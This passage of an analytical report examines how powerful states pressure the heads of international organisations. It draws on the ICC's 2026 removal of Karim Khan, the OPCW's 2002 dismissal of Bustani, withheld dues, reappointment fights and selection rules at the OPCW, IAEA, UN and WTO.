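The counting rule was stricter than the one used to end Bustani's appointment, because an abstention or absence had the same effect as a vote against. The table applies three possible rules to both votes.

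| Votes needed under each rule | Bustani, 2002 (48 for, 7 against, 145 members) | Khan, 2026 (82 for, 13 against, 125 members) |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of yes and no votes | 37: removed | 64: removed |
| Majority of all members | 73: stays | 63: removed |
| Two thirds of all members | 97: stays | 84: stays |

The vote to remove Bustani would have fallen 25 votes short under the ICC's rule for removing a Prosecutor. Khan's opponents would have been two votes short under the ICC's rule for removing judges, even if his fellow officials had recommended removal.

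Khan's lawyers complained that, during the case, a single vote by absolute majority had replaced a separate two-thirds vote on whether serious misconduct had occurred. Sierra Leone proposed a motion that would have made removal harder, but it failed, according to WXXI News' *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026). If the separate vote had needed two thirds of the votes cast, as the Assembly's decisions on matters of substance normally do, 82 votes would have been more than enough, so the change probably didn't affect the outcome. But the members had amended the disciplinary rules on 5 December 2025, days before the UN report arrived, and changing a procedure during a case invites suspicion even when the amendments are sensible.

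The Assembly also waived the loss of voting rights for seven states in arrears, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official* (2026). Because a missing vote worked in Khan's favour, the waivers could only help those who wanted him removed. Without those seven votes, at least 75 states would still have supported removal.

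A more serious defect is that the Assembly could not acquit him. If the motion had failed, the case would have gone back to the Bureau, which would have chosen a lesser punishment under the rules. Khan's lawyers also said that neither he nor they could address the states before the vote. The delegates did have his written submissions, the UN report and the judges' advice. Article 46 provides for a "full opportunity" to present evidence and make submissions, and a reviewing court would have to decide whether writing to the Bureau and the judges was enough.

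### Sanctions and the question of pretext

In February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order under which the United States sanctioned Khan. The order cited the warrants against Israeli leaders and an earlier investigation of American troops in Afghanistan. The sanctions bar Khan from entering the United States and from using American financial services. The United States later sanctioned judges and other prosecutors as well. About a week before the Assembly voted, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to dismantle the court. He said he would press members to leave and would call on countries under American military protection to reject the court's jurisdiction over US citizens.

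Craig Mokhiber, a former UN human rights official, argues in Greatreporter's *'Brick by Brick'* (2026) that a political body of states settled a disputed disciplinary case against Khan while the institution was under exceptional attack. He does not claim to know what happened between Khan and the woman. His objection to who decided the case is fair, and it would hold even if every allegation were true.

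The evidence that the allegations themselves were a pretext is much weaker. The first report reached the oversight office 17 days before Khan applied for the warrants, although people who expected the application might have acted before he filed it. FIDH found no public evidence that the staff who came forward were part of a plot. Private intelligence firms in London reportedly spent months looking for links between the complainant and Israel and found none. A second woman accused Khan of misconduct earlier in his career, which he denies. Prospect's *Donald Trump versus the ICC* (2026) reports that the complainant told CNN she had hesitated because she believed in the court and feared harming it. In 2002, by contrast, the main accuser was a government, and it refused an independent inquiry.

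The secret ballot makes it impossible to know for certain whether American pressure decided the vote. The United States is not a member of the court and had no vote, but many of its allies did. Secrecy protected them from retaliation by Washington, but it also means that no one can check whether the states most dependent on the United States voted differently from the rest, as one can with the 2002 roll call. The majority was 19 votes larger than necessary, which suggests that pressure alone did not produce the result.

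Removing Khan did not ease US pressure on the court. The State Department called it "good that he is gone" and said its plans had not changed, according to Alacaci and Guldogan. On 9 October 2026, 11 weeks after the vote, the United States sanctioned the court as a whole. It allowed certain dealings with the court for six more months and invited members to propose a solution, which Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) describes as an ultimatum. Proposals reported before the Assembly's annual session included exempting heads of state from prosecution. The United States objected to the court's power over US and Israeli nationals, so members who hoped that a new Prosecutor would calm Washington had misread the dispute.

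Khan's removal still stood when that session opened on 30 November. The two deputy prosecutors were running his office, and the Bureau had begun the search for a successor on 27 October, according to the Assembly of States Parties' *Press Releases* (2026). His lawyers had promised to challenge the decision by every available route, though a challenge was unlikely to succeed, according to Prospect.

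The ILO's tribunal is the natural place to challenge a removal, but Article 46 provides for no appeal. The tribunal has heard complaints from ICC judges about their terms of appointment, and it has expressly left open whether a Prosecutor could invoke Article 46 before it. If it accepted the case, Khan's best argument would come from the Bustani judgment, which required an effective defence before an independent and impartial body. The three judges were the only decision-makers or advisers in Khan's case who clearly fit that description, and the Bureau rejected their advice. The court could answer that its treaty, unlike the OPCW's, expressly gives the decision to the member states. In March 2023 the court's oversight office told governments they needed to consider what would happen if the tribunal overruled a removal by the Assembly, but they had not settled the question when they voted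 on Khan.

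## Pressure without dismissal: money, second terms and home governments

The Bustani judgment protects an agency head only against losing the job before the term ends. A government that wants a more obliging head can still stop paying its dues, oppose a second term, put pressure on the head through their home government, or fill senior posts with people it trusts. None of these steps requires a dismissal vote, and most involve no decision that a tribunal could set aside. Stronger protection against dismissal may therefore shift some of the pressure to these other methods.

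### The threat to withhold dues in 2002

An agency has to pay salaries every month, but its income depends on whether each member pays that year. A large contributor can put pressure on the agency's head without giving any instruction, by signalling that it may not make its next payment. In 2002, according to the AP investigation in the Sun Journal, the US delegation suggested that it would withhold its dues, 22 per cent of the budget, if Bustani stayed. This made other members fear that the OPCW would collapse.

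Bustani addressed that fear in his speech to the special session, which the OPCW circulated. He said the American share for 2002 was €12 million, and that half had already arrived. He asked whether the other €6 million was too high a price for the organisation's independence, and whether it was "this cheap". He acknowledged that the loss might reach €10 million or €12 million if like-minded members also refused to pay.

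His figures can be checked against two OPCW press releases. The first, published on 26 April, four days after the vote, gave the state of payments when Chile had just paid (OPCW, 2002). The second, *The United States Pays Its Assessed Contribution* (OPCW, 2002), followed on 15 May.

| | 26 April 2002 | 15 May 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members that had paid in full | 68 | 69 | +1 |
| Their share of all dues | 39.6% | 61.5% | +21.9 points |
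| Members that had paid in part | 15 | 14 | −1 |
| Their payments as a share of all dues | 16.2% | 5.2% | −11.0 points |

The figures are consistent with the United States alone moving from partial to full payment. It then owed 21.9 per cent of all members' dues and had already paid about half of that share. Its payment after the dismissal was about €6 million, as Bustani had said.

The timing of the payment looks bad for Washington but adds little to the evidence for the threat, which comes mainly from what delegates and officials said about it. Dues were payable in full by 1 January, but fewer than half of the 145 members had paid in full by late April. The United States has at times been behind with its payments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, a briefing for Congress.

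Bustani also underestimated what it would cost the OPCW to do without American money. Six million euros would have covered the rest of 2002, but he had three more years to serve. To replace the whole American share in 2003, the other members would have had to pay about 28 per cent more each, and many were already behind on their payments. The United States could also have withheld payment for a long time, because it would have kept its vote until it owed about €24 million, or two years' dues.

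Contributors can also use money as a reward. In October 2002, with Pfirter in office, the United States announced a voluntary contribution of $2 million, equal to nearly 4 per cent of a budget that the GAO put at about $54 million. In a statement published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, the US delegation said the money would help maintain inspections and improve the Secretariat's management. Pfirter thanked the United States but warned members that such gifts could "in no way replace" the regular budget, according to the text published by the Acronym Institute. Governments can use voluntary contributions for pressure more easily than dues, because they can stop them without breaking any rule.

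Members can also lawfully put pressure on an agency by voting for a small budget, and no tribunal can help its head when they do. Bustani told the special session that the 2003 budget had to grow by more than 20 per cent, partly to pay for 47 more staff, and that the major contributors had already refused to go above 10 per cent.

### Unpaid dues in 2025 and 2026

The OPCW is short of American money again. Director-General Sabrina Dallafior Matter emailed staff about the pause in operations planned for December 2026 and pointed to "the OPCW's largest payer", which had not paid that year's contribution in full (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*).

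By October the United States had paid only 20 per cent of the €17 million it owed for the year, according to Gregory Koblentz, an American weapons expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. If it paid nothing more before the Conference met, its unpaid dues made up about two thirds of the €20 million shortfall. The OPCW has used up an €8 million reserve and plans to pause activities including deployments to Syria. Syria's new government began destroying chemical munitions in August that its predecessor had hidden from inspectors, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

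The gap is larger than the one Bustani described, but the reporting gives no sign that Washington wants Dallafior Matter to go or has asked her for anything in particular. The State Department said it supports the OPCW's mission and constantly assesses whether the agency can handle American taxpayers' money responsibly, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's summary of a Washington Post report (*США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP*, 2026). *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) notes that the department had itself described two of the agencies now short of funds as directly advancing US national security.

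A vague complaint may be harder for a Director-General to deal with than a specific threat, because she has to guess what would satisfy it. A cautious Director-General might put off anything likely to annoy Washington until the money came.

The Trump administration openly asked for sweeping reforms at the United Nations in return for continued support. In August 2026 it told Congress that it planned to pay $850 million of the roughly $5 billion it owed, according to Amiri and Lee (*US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*, 2026). At the end of September the United States still owed $4.26 billion.

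Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) traces some of that debt to 1994, when Congress capped the American share of peacekeeping costs at 25 per cent. The UN currently charges 26.15 per cent, so arrears build up whatever an administration thinks of the Secretary-General.

The usual penalty for unpaid UN dues, losing the vote in the General Assembly, does little to restrain a large debtor. The penalty depends on how many years' dues a member has missed, so a country with a large share can withhold hundreds of millions of dollars before losing its vote. Venezuela lost its vote while owing $38 million, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*.

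### Refusing a second term

A head who hopes for reappointment has to stay on good terms with whoever can prevent it. This can affect decisions throughout the first term, even if nobody mentions reappointment.

Boutros Boutros-Ghali, an Egyptian lawyer and diplomat, became UN Secretary-General in January 1992 for a five-year term. In June 1996 the Clinton administration announced it would oppose a second term. It complained that he was reforming the UN too slowly, and argued that while he stayed, Congress would not pay the American arrears, which exceeded $1 billion. It was also an election year, and Clinton's Republican opponent, Bob Dole, had attacked Boutros-Ghali in his campaign.

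The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. On 19 November 1996, 14 of the Council's 15 members voted for Boutros-Ghali, but the United States vetoed him. Kofi Annan of Ghana took over in January 1997. Congress did not agree to pay most of the arrears until 1999, and then only on conditions, much later than the administration's argument for a new Secretary-General had implied.

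The United States tried something similar at the IAEA and failed. Mohamed ElBaradei, another Egyptian lawyer, had led the agency since 1997. Early in 2003 he told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and American officials later thought him too soft on Iran. When he sought a third term, Washington objected, citing an informal rule among large contributors that agency heads should serve no more than two terms.

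In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that the Bush administration had dozens of intercepted phone calls between ElBaradei and Iranian diplomats and was searching them for material that could help remove him. The paper's sources said the calls contained no evidence of improper conduct, although some officials thought they showed a lack of impartiality.

The United States could not find a candidate to run against Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General. Alexander Downer, Australia's foreign minister, declined to stand, and nominations closed at the end of 2004 with ElBaradei unopposed. In June 2005, after ElBaradei met Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, the United States dropped its objection and the IAEA's Board reappointed him by consensus. He and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

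The United States blocked Boutros-Ghali in 1996 but failed to block ElBaradei in 2005, mostly because the voting rules were different. In the Security Council, its veto was enough to defeat Boutros-Ghali, even though the vote was 14 to 1 in his favor. The IAEA's Board has no veto. It has 35 members and appoints the Director General by a two-thirds majority, so with everyone voting the United States needed 11 allies to block ElBaradei.

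Allies and public standing still mattered, because a veto causes deadlock until the other members accept someone else. In 1996 Washington made that easier by indicating that it would support another African, and Annan was available. In 2005 Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and had little reason to want a new head of the IAEA. The failure to find weapons in Iraq had also made ElBaradei look right and Washington look wrong. This is a guess, but the story about the intercepts may also have helped him by making the campaign against him look underhand.

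Robert Watson's defeat at the UN's climate panel is a borderline case. On 19 April 2002 the panel's member governments chose Rajendra Pachauri of India over Watson by 76 votes to 49. The United States had backed Pachauri. A year earlier, ExxonMobil's Washington office had asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could get Watson replaced.

The American campaign against Watson was certainly pressure, but his term was over and the United States had one vote like every other country. Many developing countries also had their own reasons for wanting a chair from the developing world. Governments must be free to campaign against an incumbent in an open election, or reappointment would become automatic. But Watson's successors know what happened to him and may be more careful about offending Washington.

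Governments can't use reappointment to pressure a head who doesn't want another term or can't have one. Bustani was in his second and last term, so the United States could not threaten to deny him a third, and waiting for him to leave would have taken three years. That may be one reason it tried to dismiss him. A non-renewable term would remove this pressure from the start, but governments could still apply pressure through money or the head's home government.

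### The home government

Many agency heads come from a national foreign service and expect to return to it, so their own government decides their next post. If another state complains about an agency head, that government can raise the complaint with them privately, with no vote and no public record. It may also want to please the complaining state for reasons unrelated to the agency, such as a trade negotiation.

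The United States first tried to remove Bustani through his home government, by asking Brazil to recall him. In his speech to the special session, Bustani said the demand was that he resign and be "reassigned", which he called a flagrant violation of the Convention. By then he had spent 36 years in the Brazilian foreign service, so a recall with the offer of a good embassy would have been hard for him to refuse.

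Brazil did not cooperate, and Bustani's career survived. By 2005 he was its ambassador in London. When the AP investigated his dismissal that year, he indicated through an intermediary that he had nothing to add to his earlier statements. The AP described his position as sensitive, presumably because an ambassador can't easily quarrel in public with a friendly government. So one of the most important witnesses stayed quiet while the US Senate was considering Bolton's nomination. Depending on a government for the next job can lead an agency head to stay silent after leaving office or, much more harmfully, to obey that government while still in it.

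A recall works only if the home government agrees to it. Brazil, a large country that valued having one of its diplomats in the post, did not. A head from a state that depended more heavily on American aid or protection might have left by February, and the other members would have heard only that he was taking up a new position. It is hard to know how often this happens, because a successful recall looks like an ordinary career move. A powerful state can also put pressure on an official directly, as the United States did when it sanctioned Karim Khan.

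### Staff and information

An agency head depends on senior staff to prepare decisions and carry them out. If those staff owe their posts to a particular government, that government may learn of decisions before they are final, or be able to slow them down afterwards. Bustani told the special session that just after his election he had to fight to choose colleagues for their competence instead of giving in to political pressure. He also said he had refused to defer to the individuals whom some members wanted in charge.

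In a speech the day after the dismissal, printed in Disarmament Diplomacy, Mahley said he wanted the next Director-General to give qualified staff more freedom, and to consult key officials and key delegations informally before making recommendations on important issues. This is sensible management advice, but if the key delegations chose the key officials, a Director-General who follows it will hear the same governments' views from both groups.

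Agency heads can also favor some countries over others. Research on UN staffing suggests that a head's home country, and countries closely connected to it, tend to gain professional posts during the head's term. It also links a concentration of staff in fewer nationalities to somewhat lower performance.

An official's nationality is weak evidence of disloyalty. Nobody showed that Gee, the Australian deputy whom Washington wanted to protect, took instructions from any government. Member states also have a legitimate interest in having some of their nationals on the staff. The danger to independence is greater when a government can decide who gets a particular post and whether that person keeps it.

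Inspectors also need information that they can't collect themselves, such as intercepted messages or the accounts of defectors. Governments with large intelligence services can influence an agency's work by choosing which leads to pass on. Early in 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's staff concluded that they were forgeries, and ElBaradei told the Security Council so on 7 March. An agency with good analysts can test the leads it receives, but it can't easily find out what a government has held back.

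Governments can also use an agency to collect intelligence for themselves. UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s, borrowed most of its inspectors from governments. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors directly, and its head, Hans Blix, would accept intelligence from governments but would not trade inspection findings for it. Such rules make an agency less dependent on governments, but it still needs their intelligence.

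### Research on funding and autonomy

International organisations often depend on a few of their many contributors. According to Legis1, the United States, China and Japan pay 22, 20 and 6.9 per cent of the UN's regular budget, so three of its 193 members provide almost half. If one of them stops paying, the others can't easily make up the difference. At the end of September 2025, 57 members owed $1.87 billion, of which the United States owed $1.5 billion, according to the United Nations' *With Member States Still Owing $1.87 Billion in Mandatory Contributions*.

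A count of contributors can be misleading. In *Paying for Multilateralism*, Silva-Muller and Gassmann compiled records of more than 30,000 contributions to 16 large organisations in Geneva between 2000 and 2020, and identified at least 1,146 funders. But an agency with hundreds of funders is still exposed to pressure if two or three of them pay for most of its work.

Ege and Bauer (2017), in *How Financial Resources Affect the Autonomy of International Public Administrations*, studied financial and personnel data from 15 UN agencies over time. They found that higher voluntary contributions were associated with more staff. This is ambiguous evidence about independence, because a larger staff can do more without help from governments, but some of the posts may disappear when a donor loses interest.

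*Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?* reviews research suggesting that organisations with more autonomy in practice tend to perform better. One study of 53 organisations argued that formal rules can't guarantee autonomy from governments, and attributed it instead to alliances with partners other than states and to technically complex work. Because the data cover a single point in time, it is hard to tell whether autonomy improves performance or governments interfere less with organisations that already work well.

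That conclusion should lower expectations of what a well-drafted treaty can do, but it probably goes too far if it means the rules hardly matter. A different voting rule, for example, would have given Boutros-Ghali a second term. The most important question for an inspectorate is whether its head softens a finding or avoids a site to keep a large contributor happy, and none of these results measures that directly.

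### The case for letting contributors have leverage

But large contributors have a serious case for having influence beyond their votes. In 2002 the United States paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget and had one vote in 145. A majority that pays very little can outvote the states that pay for nearly everything, and those states may leave if they have no other way to influence the agency. Mahley reminded the Conference that his country was both a major contributor and "extensively impacted" by inspections. A verification agency is of little use without the states that most need inspecting, so it may have to accept some influence from them to keep them as members.

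Recent American withdrawals show that this risk is real. In 2025 the United States announced that it would leave the World Health Organization and review its contributions to all international organisations, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Balancing Act* (2025). In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, The Spokesman-Review reported. The United States also refused to pay its WHO dues for 2024 and 2025, and WHO cut its 2026–27 budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, according to Expansión's *¿Pandemia por H2N3 K?* (2025).

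But the influence that comes with being a large contributor doesn't reliably keep a state in an organization. The United States left WHO even though it had been the agency's largest contributor.

The argument also justifies some kinds of leverage much better than others. A contributor can openly vote against the budget, ask for an audit, back a rival candidate or decline to give voluntary money, and the other members can respond. Withholding dues to force out the chief inspector is harder to defend, because it breaks a legal duty and lets one member override the rest.

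The hardest case would be a state that really would withdraw unless the agency's head left. The members would then have to weigh the agency's independence against the participation of a state it most needs to inspect. Bustani's speech is little help with that choice, because he considered only the cost of the missing dues. If the United States had left the Convention, the OPCW would also have lost access to the American stockpile, which no increase in the other members' contributions could have replaced.

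## Selecting an agency head: nomination, blocking power and length of term

A government that can decide who becomes an agency head has less need to threaten that person later. Its influence depends on who may nominate candidates, who can block them and how long the winner serves.

Nomination rules affect whom the head is indebted to. If only governments can nominate candidates, every candidate needs a sponsor, usually their own government. Ambitious people also avoid offending those who could block their appointment, often years before they become candidates. The length of the term, and whether it is renewable, determine when the head must seek the same governments' support again.

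| | Who nominates | Who appoints | Fewest members that can block | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Member states | Conference, on the Executive Council's recommendation | 14 of the Council's 41 | Four years, renewable once |
| IAEA | Member states | Board, with the General Conference's approval | 12 of the Board's 35, if all vote | Four years, renewable, with no fixed limit |
| UN | One or more member states | General Assembly, on the Security Council's recommendation | One permanent member | Five years, by custom renewable once |
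| WTO | Member states, for their own nationals | General Council, by consensus | Any one member | Four years, renewable once |

### The OPCW in 2025

The OPCW started looking for its current Director-General more than 16 months before the post fell vacant. In March 2025 the Executive Council approved the timetable in the OPCW's *Road Map for the Process of the Appointment of the Next Director-General* (2025), which gave members until 16 May to nominate candidates.

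Eleven states put forward one candidate each, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Current Status of the Process of the Appointment* (2025). Four of the states were African, four Eastern European and two Latin American, and the other was Switzerland. The candidates met each of the five regional groups in early June. The programme for 7 July gave each candidate 35 minutes before the Council, including one question from each group. The Secretariat was to send them the questions the Friday before, so the session could test their preparation but not how they would react to an awkward demand.

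Meanwhile the Council's chair consulted the regional groups, and any delegation that asked, to find a candidate the Council could recommend. On 18 September the government of Botswana withdrew the candidate it had nominated, as the OPCW's *Withdrawal by the Permanent Representation of the Republic of Botswana* (2025) records.

On 10 October the Council recommended Sabrina Dallafior Matter, then Switzerland's ambassador to Finland. It did so by consensus, according to Xinhua's *Sabrina Dallafior appointed as next OPCW director-general* (2025), and the Conference appointed her without objection on 27 November. Her term began on 25 July 2026, so she had almost eight months to prepare.

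No single state could have vetoed her, because at least 14 Council members would have had to withhold their votes. But no votes are counted in private consultations, and a chair looking for consensus may drop a candidate as soon as one important member objects, so it is hard to know whether a large contributor ruled anyone out.

The same rule will apply if Dallafior Matter seeks a second term. She could displease one powerful member and still be reappointed if 28 Council members voted for her over its objection.

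### The IAEA's two-thirds vote

The IAEA's Board of Governors appoints the Director General by two thirds of the votes cast, a rule that helped ElBaradei win a third term. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, then approves the appointment.

The contest to succeed him in 2009 was very close. A first attempt in March produced no winner. On 2 July Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat whom the United States favoured, received 23 votes in favour and 11 against, with one abstention, or 67.6 per cent of the votes cast. If the abstaining government had voted no, his share would have been 65.7 per cent, short of the required two-thirds.

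A majority vote doesn't guarantee that the winner is independent of the states that supported him. In an October 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later released, American diplomats reported that Amano had repeatedly told their ambassador he was "solidly in the U.S. court" on key strategic decisions, including senior appointments and Iran. This is the diplomats' account, and an incoming head had reason to flatter a major contributor. Even so, other members who read the cable could reasonably have doubted his impartiality on Iran.

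The IAEA also had no set criteria for its Board to use in judging candidates, according to *Selection and Conditions of Service of Executive Heads in the United Nations* (Zahran, Fall and Roman-Morey, 2009), a review for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit. The World Health Organization had seven, including a public health background and competence in management. Governments can still choose a friend when there are written criteria, but it is more embarrassing if that friend is unqualified.

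### The Security Council's veto in 2026

A candidate for UN Secretary-General needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes, with no permanent member voting against, to be recommended to the General Assembly. According to the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika, the Assembly has never rejected a recommendation.

The early stages of selecting a UN Secretary-General have become more open. Candidates in 2026 had to publish a vision statement, disclose their campaign funding and take part in webcast dialogues, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. A state can also nominate another country's national. Two Ecuadorians ran without Ecuador's nomination, according to *End the UNSC control on picking the next UN chief*, an opinion article in Hindustan Times. This weakens the home government's hold over a candidate, though candidates still need a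 government to nominate them. They even receive the results of the Security Council's informal polls through the ambassadors of the states that nominated them, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026).

None of this affected the veto. In mid-October, each of the seven candidates then in the race had at least two votes against them from permanent members, according to Khaleej Times' *Lana Nusseibeh announces candidacy* (2026).

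In the tenth poll, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the head of the UN's trade and development body, received 11 votes in favour and four against, including two from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, an Emirati diplomat who entered the race late, received eight in favour and five against, including one from a permanent member. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports these figures.

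The OPCW's Executive Council requires a two-thirds majority of all its members. Under a similar rule, Grynspan would have needed ten votes and would have won, although governments might have voted differently under that rule, especially since these polls were not binding.

By 4 December the Council had recommended nobody, and António Guterres was due to leave on the 31st. The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the Council might have to make "contingency plans". Massoud (2026) points out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* that the UN Charter has no provision for a Council that cannot agree.

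The Assembly got around a deadlock once before, in 1950, when the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General. The Assembly extended his term without a Security Council recommendation. The Soviet government then refused to deal with him, and he announced his resignation in November 1952.

The ballots are secret, so candidates cannot be sure which permanent member is blocking them, and their safest course is to offend none of the five. Rafael Grossi ran for UN Secretary-General while still head of the IAEA, so governments with a strong interest in his nuclear inspections could also decide on his promotion. There is no sign that he softened a finding to please them, and three permanent members opposed him in the tenth poll. But he had a conflict of interest, and limiting the number of terms at the IAEA would not remove it.

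### The WTO and the hundred-day block

Any WTO member can block a candidate. When Roberto Azevêdo stepped down as Director-General in August 2020, a year early, members nominated eight people to replace him. The chair of the General Council and two colleagues privately asked each delegation for its preferences, then cut the field to five and later to two.

On 28 October they reported that Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, a former Nigerian finance minister, had the best chance of attracting a consensus. Only the United States refused to join it, and backed South Korea's trade minister, Yoo Myung-hee. The WTO's rules allowed its 164 members to vote as a last resort, but they did not do so. Many were reluctant to set a precedent for outvoting a member, particularly one so powerful.

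The American block on Okonjo-Iweala's appointment lasted 100 days. On 5 February 2021 Yoo withdrew and the new Biden administration endorsed Okonjo-Iweala, whom the members appointed ten days later. An American election ended the deadlock, and nothing in the WTO's procedure would have ended it if Donald Trump had won. The organisation had no Director-General, even an acting one, for six months, because the members also couldn't agree on which of the four deputies should stand in.

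The members avoided that risk with her second term by starting the process early, on 8 October 2024, with a deadline of 8 November for nominations, according to Freight News. Nobody stood against her, and they reappointed her on 29 November, nine months before her first term ended and less than two months before Trump returned to office. Early renewal shortens the time a head spends worrying about reappointment. It also means that members decide before seeing the whole first term, as they did with Bustani in 2000.

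### Which countries get the top posts

Nationals of the most powerful states have rarely held these four posts. By December 2026 the OPCW had had five heads, the IAEA six, the UN nine and the WTO seven. Only two of those 27 came from permanent members of the Security Council. Sterling Cole, an American, was the IAEA's first Director General, and Pascal Lamy, a Frenchman, led the WTO from 2005 to 2013.

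At some other organisations, a few governments have in effect reserved the top job for their own nationals. The World Bank's presidents have all been American and the International Monetary Fund's managing directors all European. Zahran and colleagues found that the UN's trade and industrial development bodies had always had heads from developing countries. They concluded that politics had generally prevailed over regional rotation and gender balance. They also counted 11 organisations that had never had a female head, including the UN and the IAEA.

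The OPCW fits this pattern. Its first two Directors-General were Latin American, and the next three came from the Western group, which includes Turkey. Eight of the 11 candidates in 2025 came from African and Eastern European states, but no one from either region has held the post.

The economists Paul Novosad and Eric Werker studied the nationalities of senior officials in the UN Secretariat over 60 years. They found that small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries were the most overrepresented, and that countries that invested more in diplomacy tended to hold more senior posts. Their study also covers the level below the Secretary-General, so it is better evidence of who gets influential jobs than of who wins a contest like the one in 2026.

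An agency head from a middle-sized country may look more neutral than an American or a Russian, but a smaller state may find it harder to refuse when a great power asks it to rein in its former diplomat, as the United States asked Brazil to do in 2002. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to independence unless one knows how much the home government needs from the states under inspection.

### Consensus or a qualified majority

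Choosing a head by consensus helps an inspectorate, which needs every member to let its inspectors in, because the head starts without declared opponents. A head who won by 23 votes to 11 has to win over governments that voted for someone else. This can go badly when the opponent is a great power, as it did for Trygve Lie after 1950, when the Soviet Union refused to recognise him as UN Secretary-General.

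But the search for a candidate whom no member opposes favours people who have avoided controversy. A diplomat who once published an unwelcome finding about a powerful country may lose to one who has published nothing, leaving the agency with a head who has wide support but no record of taking positions that powerful countries dislike.

It is difficult to measure how often this happens, and governments can misjudge their candidate. The permanent members agreed on Dag Hammarskjöld in 1953 largely because they expected a quiet administrator, but by 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was demanding his resignation. Hammarskjöld refused. Bustani too had every member government's formal approval when he was reappointed by acclamation, less than two years before the United States decided he must go.

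Consensus also makes the support of the last government to agree very valuable. Zahran and colleagues heard allegations that candidates or their governments had offered delegates gifts and trips, and had promised jobs, contracts or donations, in return for votes. A candidate under a two-thirds rule can refuse an improper request and look for support elsewhere, but a candidate who needs consensus can't replace a government that holds out. Small states don't gain much from their equal right to block a candidate, because the others can usually press a small state to give way, whereas in 2020 they waited for Washington.

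Public hearings are a partial remedy, since a candidate who has publicly promised to treat all members alike will find it harder to promise one of them special treatment. Zahran and colleagues recommended that every agency hold hearings or meetings with the candidates, but they did not ask for these to be public, and some of the examples they praised were private. Some agencies replied, in comments published by the United Nations (2010), that hearings were unlikely to have much effect on a process that was "primarily political in nature".

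A two-thirds rule seems the better choice for an inspectorate, provided that members first seriously try to reach consensus and must vote by a set deadline if they fail. Most heads would still start with wide support, and no single state could keep the post empty. However, a powerful member will sometimes have to accept a head it voted against, and it may retaliate by withholding money or cooperation.

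### One long term or two shorter ones

In December 2025 Ban Ki-moon, who served two terms as UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council that his successors should serve a single seven-year term (Massoud 2025, *Ban Ki-moon calls for single seven-year term for next UN chief*). He said that two five-year terms made the Secretary-General "too dependent on the permanent members of this council", as quoted in VOI's *Ban Ki-moon wants the next UN Secretary-General to serve seven years*.

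Deen (2025), in *Is the UN Ready for a Non-Renewable 7-YearTerm for the Secretary-General?*, traces the idea of a non-renewable seven-year term at least as far back as a 1996 study sponsored by the Dag Hammarskjöld and Ford foundations, which argued that seven years would allow far-reaching plans. The United States vetoed a second term for Boutros-Ghali the same year.

The argument for abolishing the second term is strongest at the UN. A 1946 General Assembly resolution, reprinted by Zahran and colleagues, applies the same voting rules to a renewal as to a first appointment, so any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a Secretary-General's second term. No single member has that power at the OPCW, so abolishing the second term there would gain less.

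A non-renewable term would also stop heads from campaigning while in office. Zahran and colleagues warned that internal candidates could use an agency's staff, travel and contacts to win votes. They saw no practical way to suspend a serving head who wanted another term.

Critics reply that a head who can't be reappointed has less reason to work hard or listen to members. Re-election is also the closest thing most agency heads have to a performance review. If the head turns out to be weak, members can let a four-year term expire without making any accusation. Under a seven-year term, they would have to keep the same person for three more years or start an open dispute.

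This objection would be more convincing if members used renewal decisions to remove weak heads. Of the 13 people who led the UN or the OPCW before Dallafior Matter, counting Guterres, 12 received a second term or an extension. The exception was Boutros-Ghali, whose second term was blocked by a single powerful state. Some of the 12 may have worked harder because they wanted to stay, and these figures don't measure that. But renewal has done very little to remove poor performers in these two organisations.

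Letting a term expire is the least painful way to remove a weak head, but there are others. Zahran and colleagues recommended regular performance appraisals by a committee of member states, similar to those at the World Bank, and a termination allowance in each head's contract. An allowance could make an agreed departure easier, but it could also make it easier to push out a good head with a payment and a polite statement.

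They preferred a maximum of two terms of up to five years each, mainly because turnover would bring new ideas and a better regional and gender balance. They did not recommend the single term that some governments had proposed.

Member states have shown interest in a single term for the Secretary-General but have not adopted it. More than two thirds of them called for a serious discussion of the idea, according to *UN Debates Further Reform of the Secretary-General Selection Process*, an undated article by 1 for 8 Billion, a campaign that supports it. Liechtenstein argued that a single term would make the Secretary-General accountable to all members instead of a powerful few. UNA-UK, a British association that helped to run the campaign, says earlier drafts of one General Assembly resolution included favourable wording on the proposal, but the final text did not.

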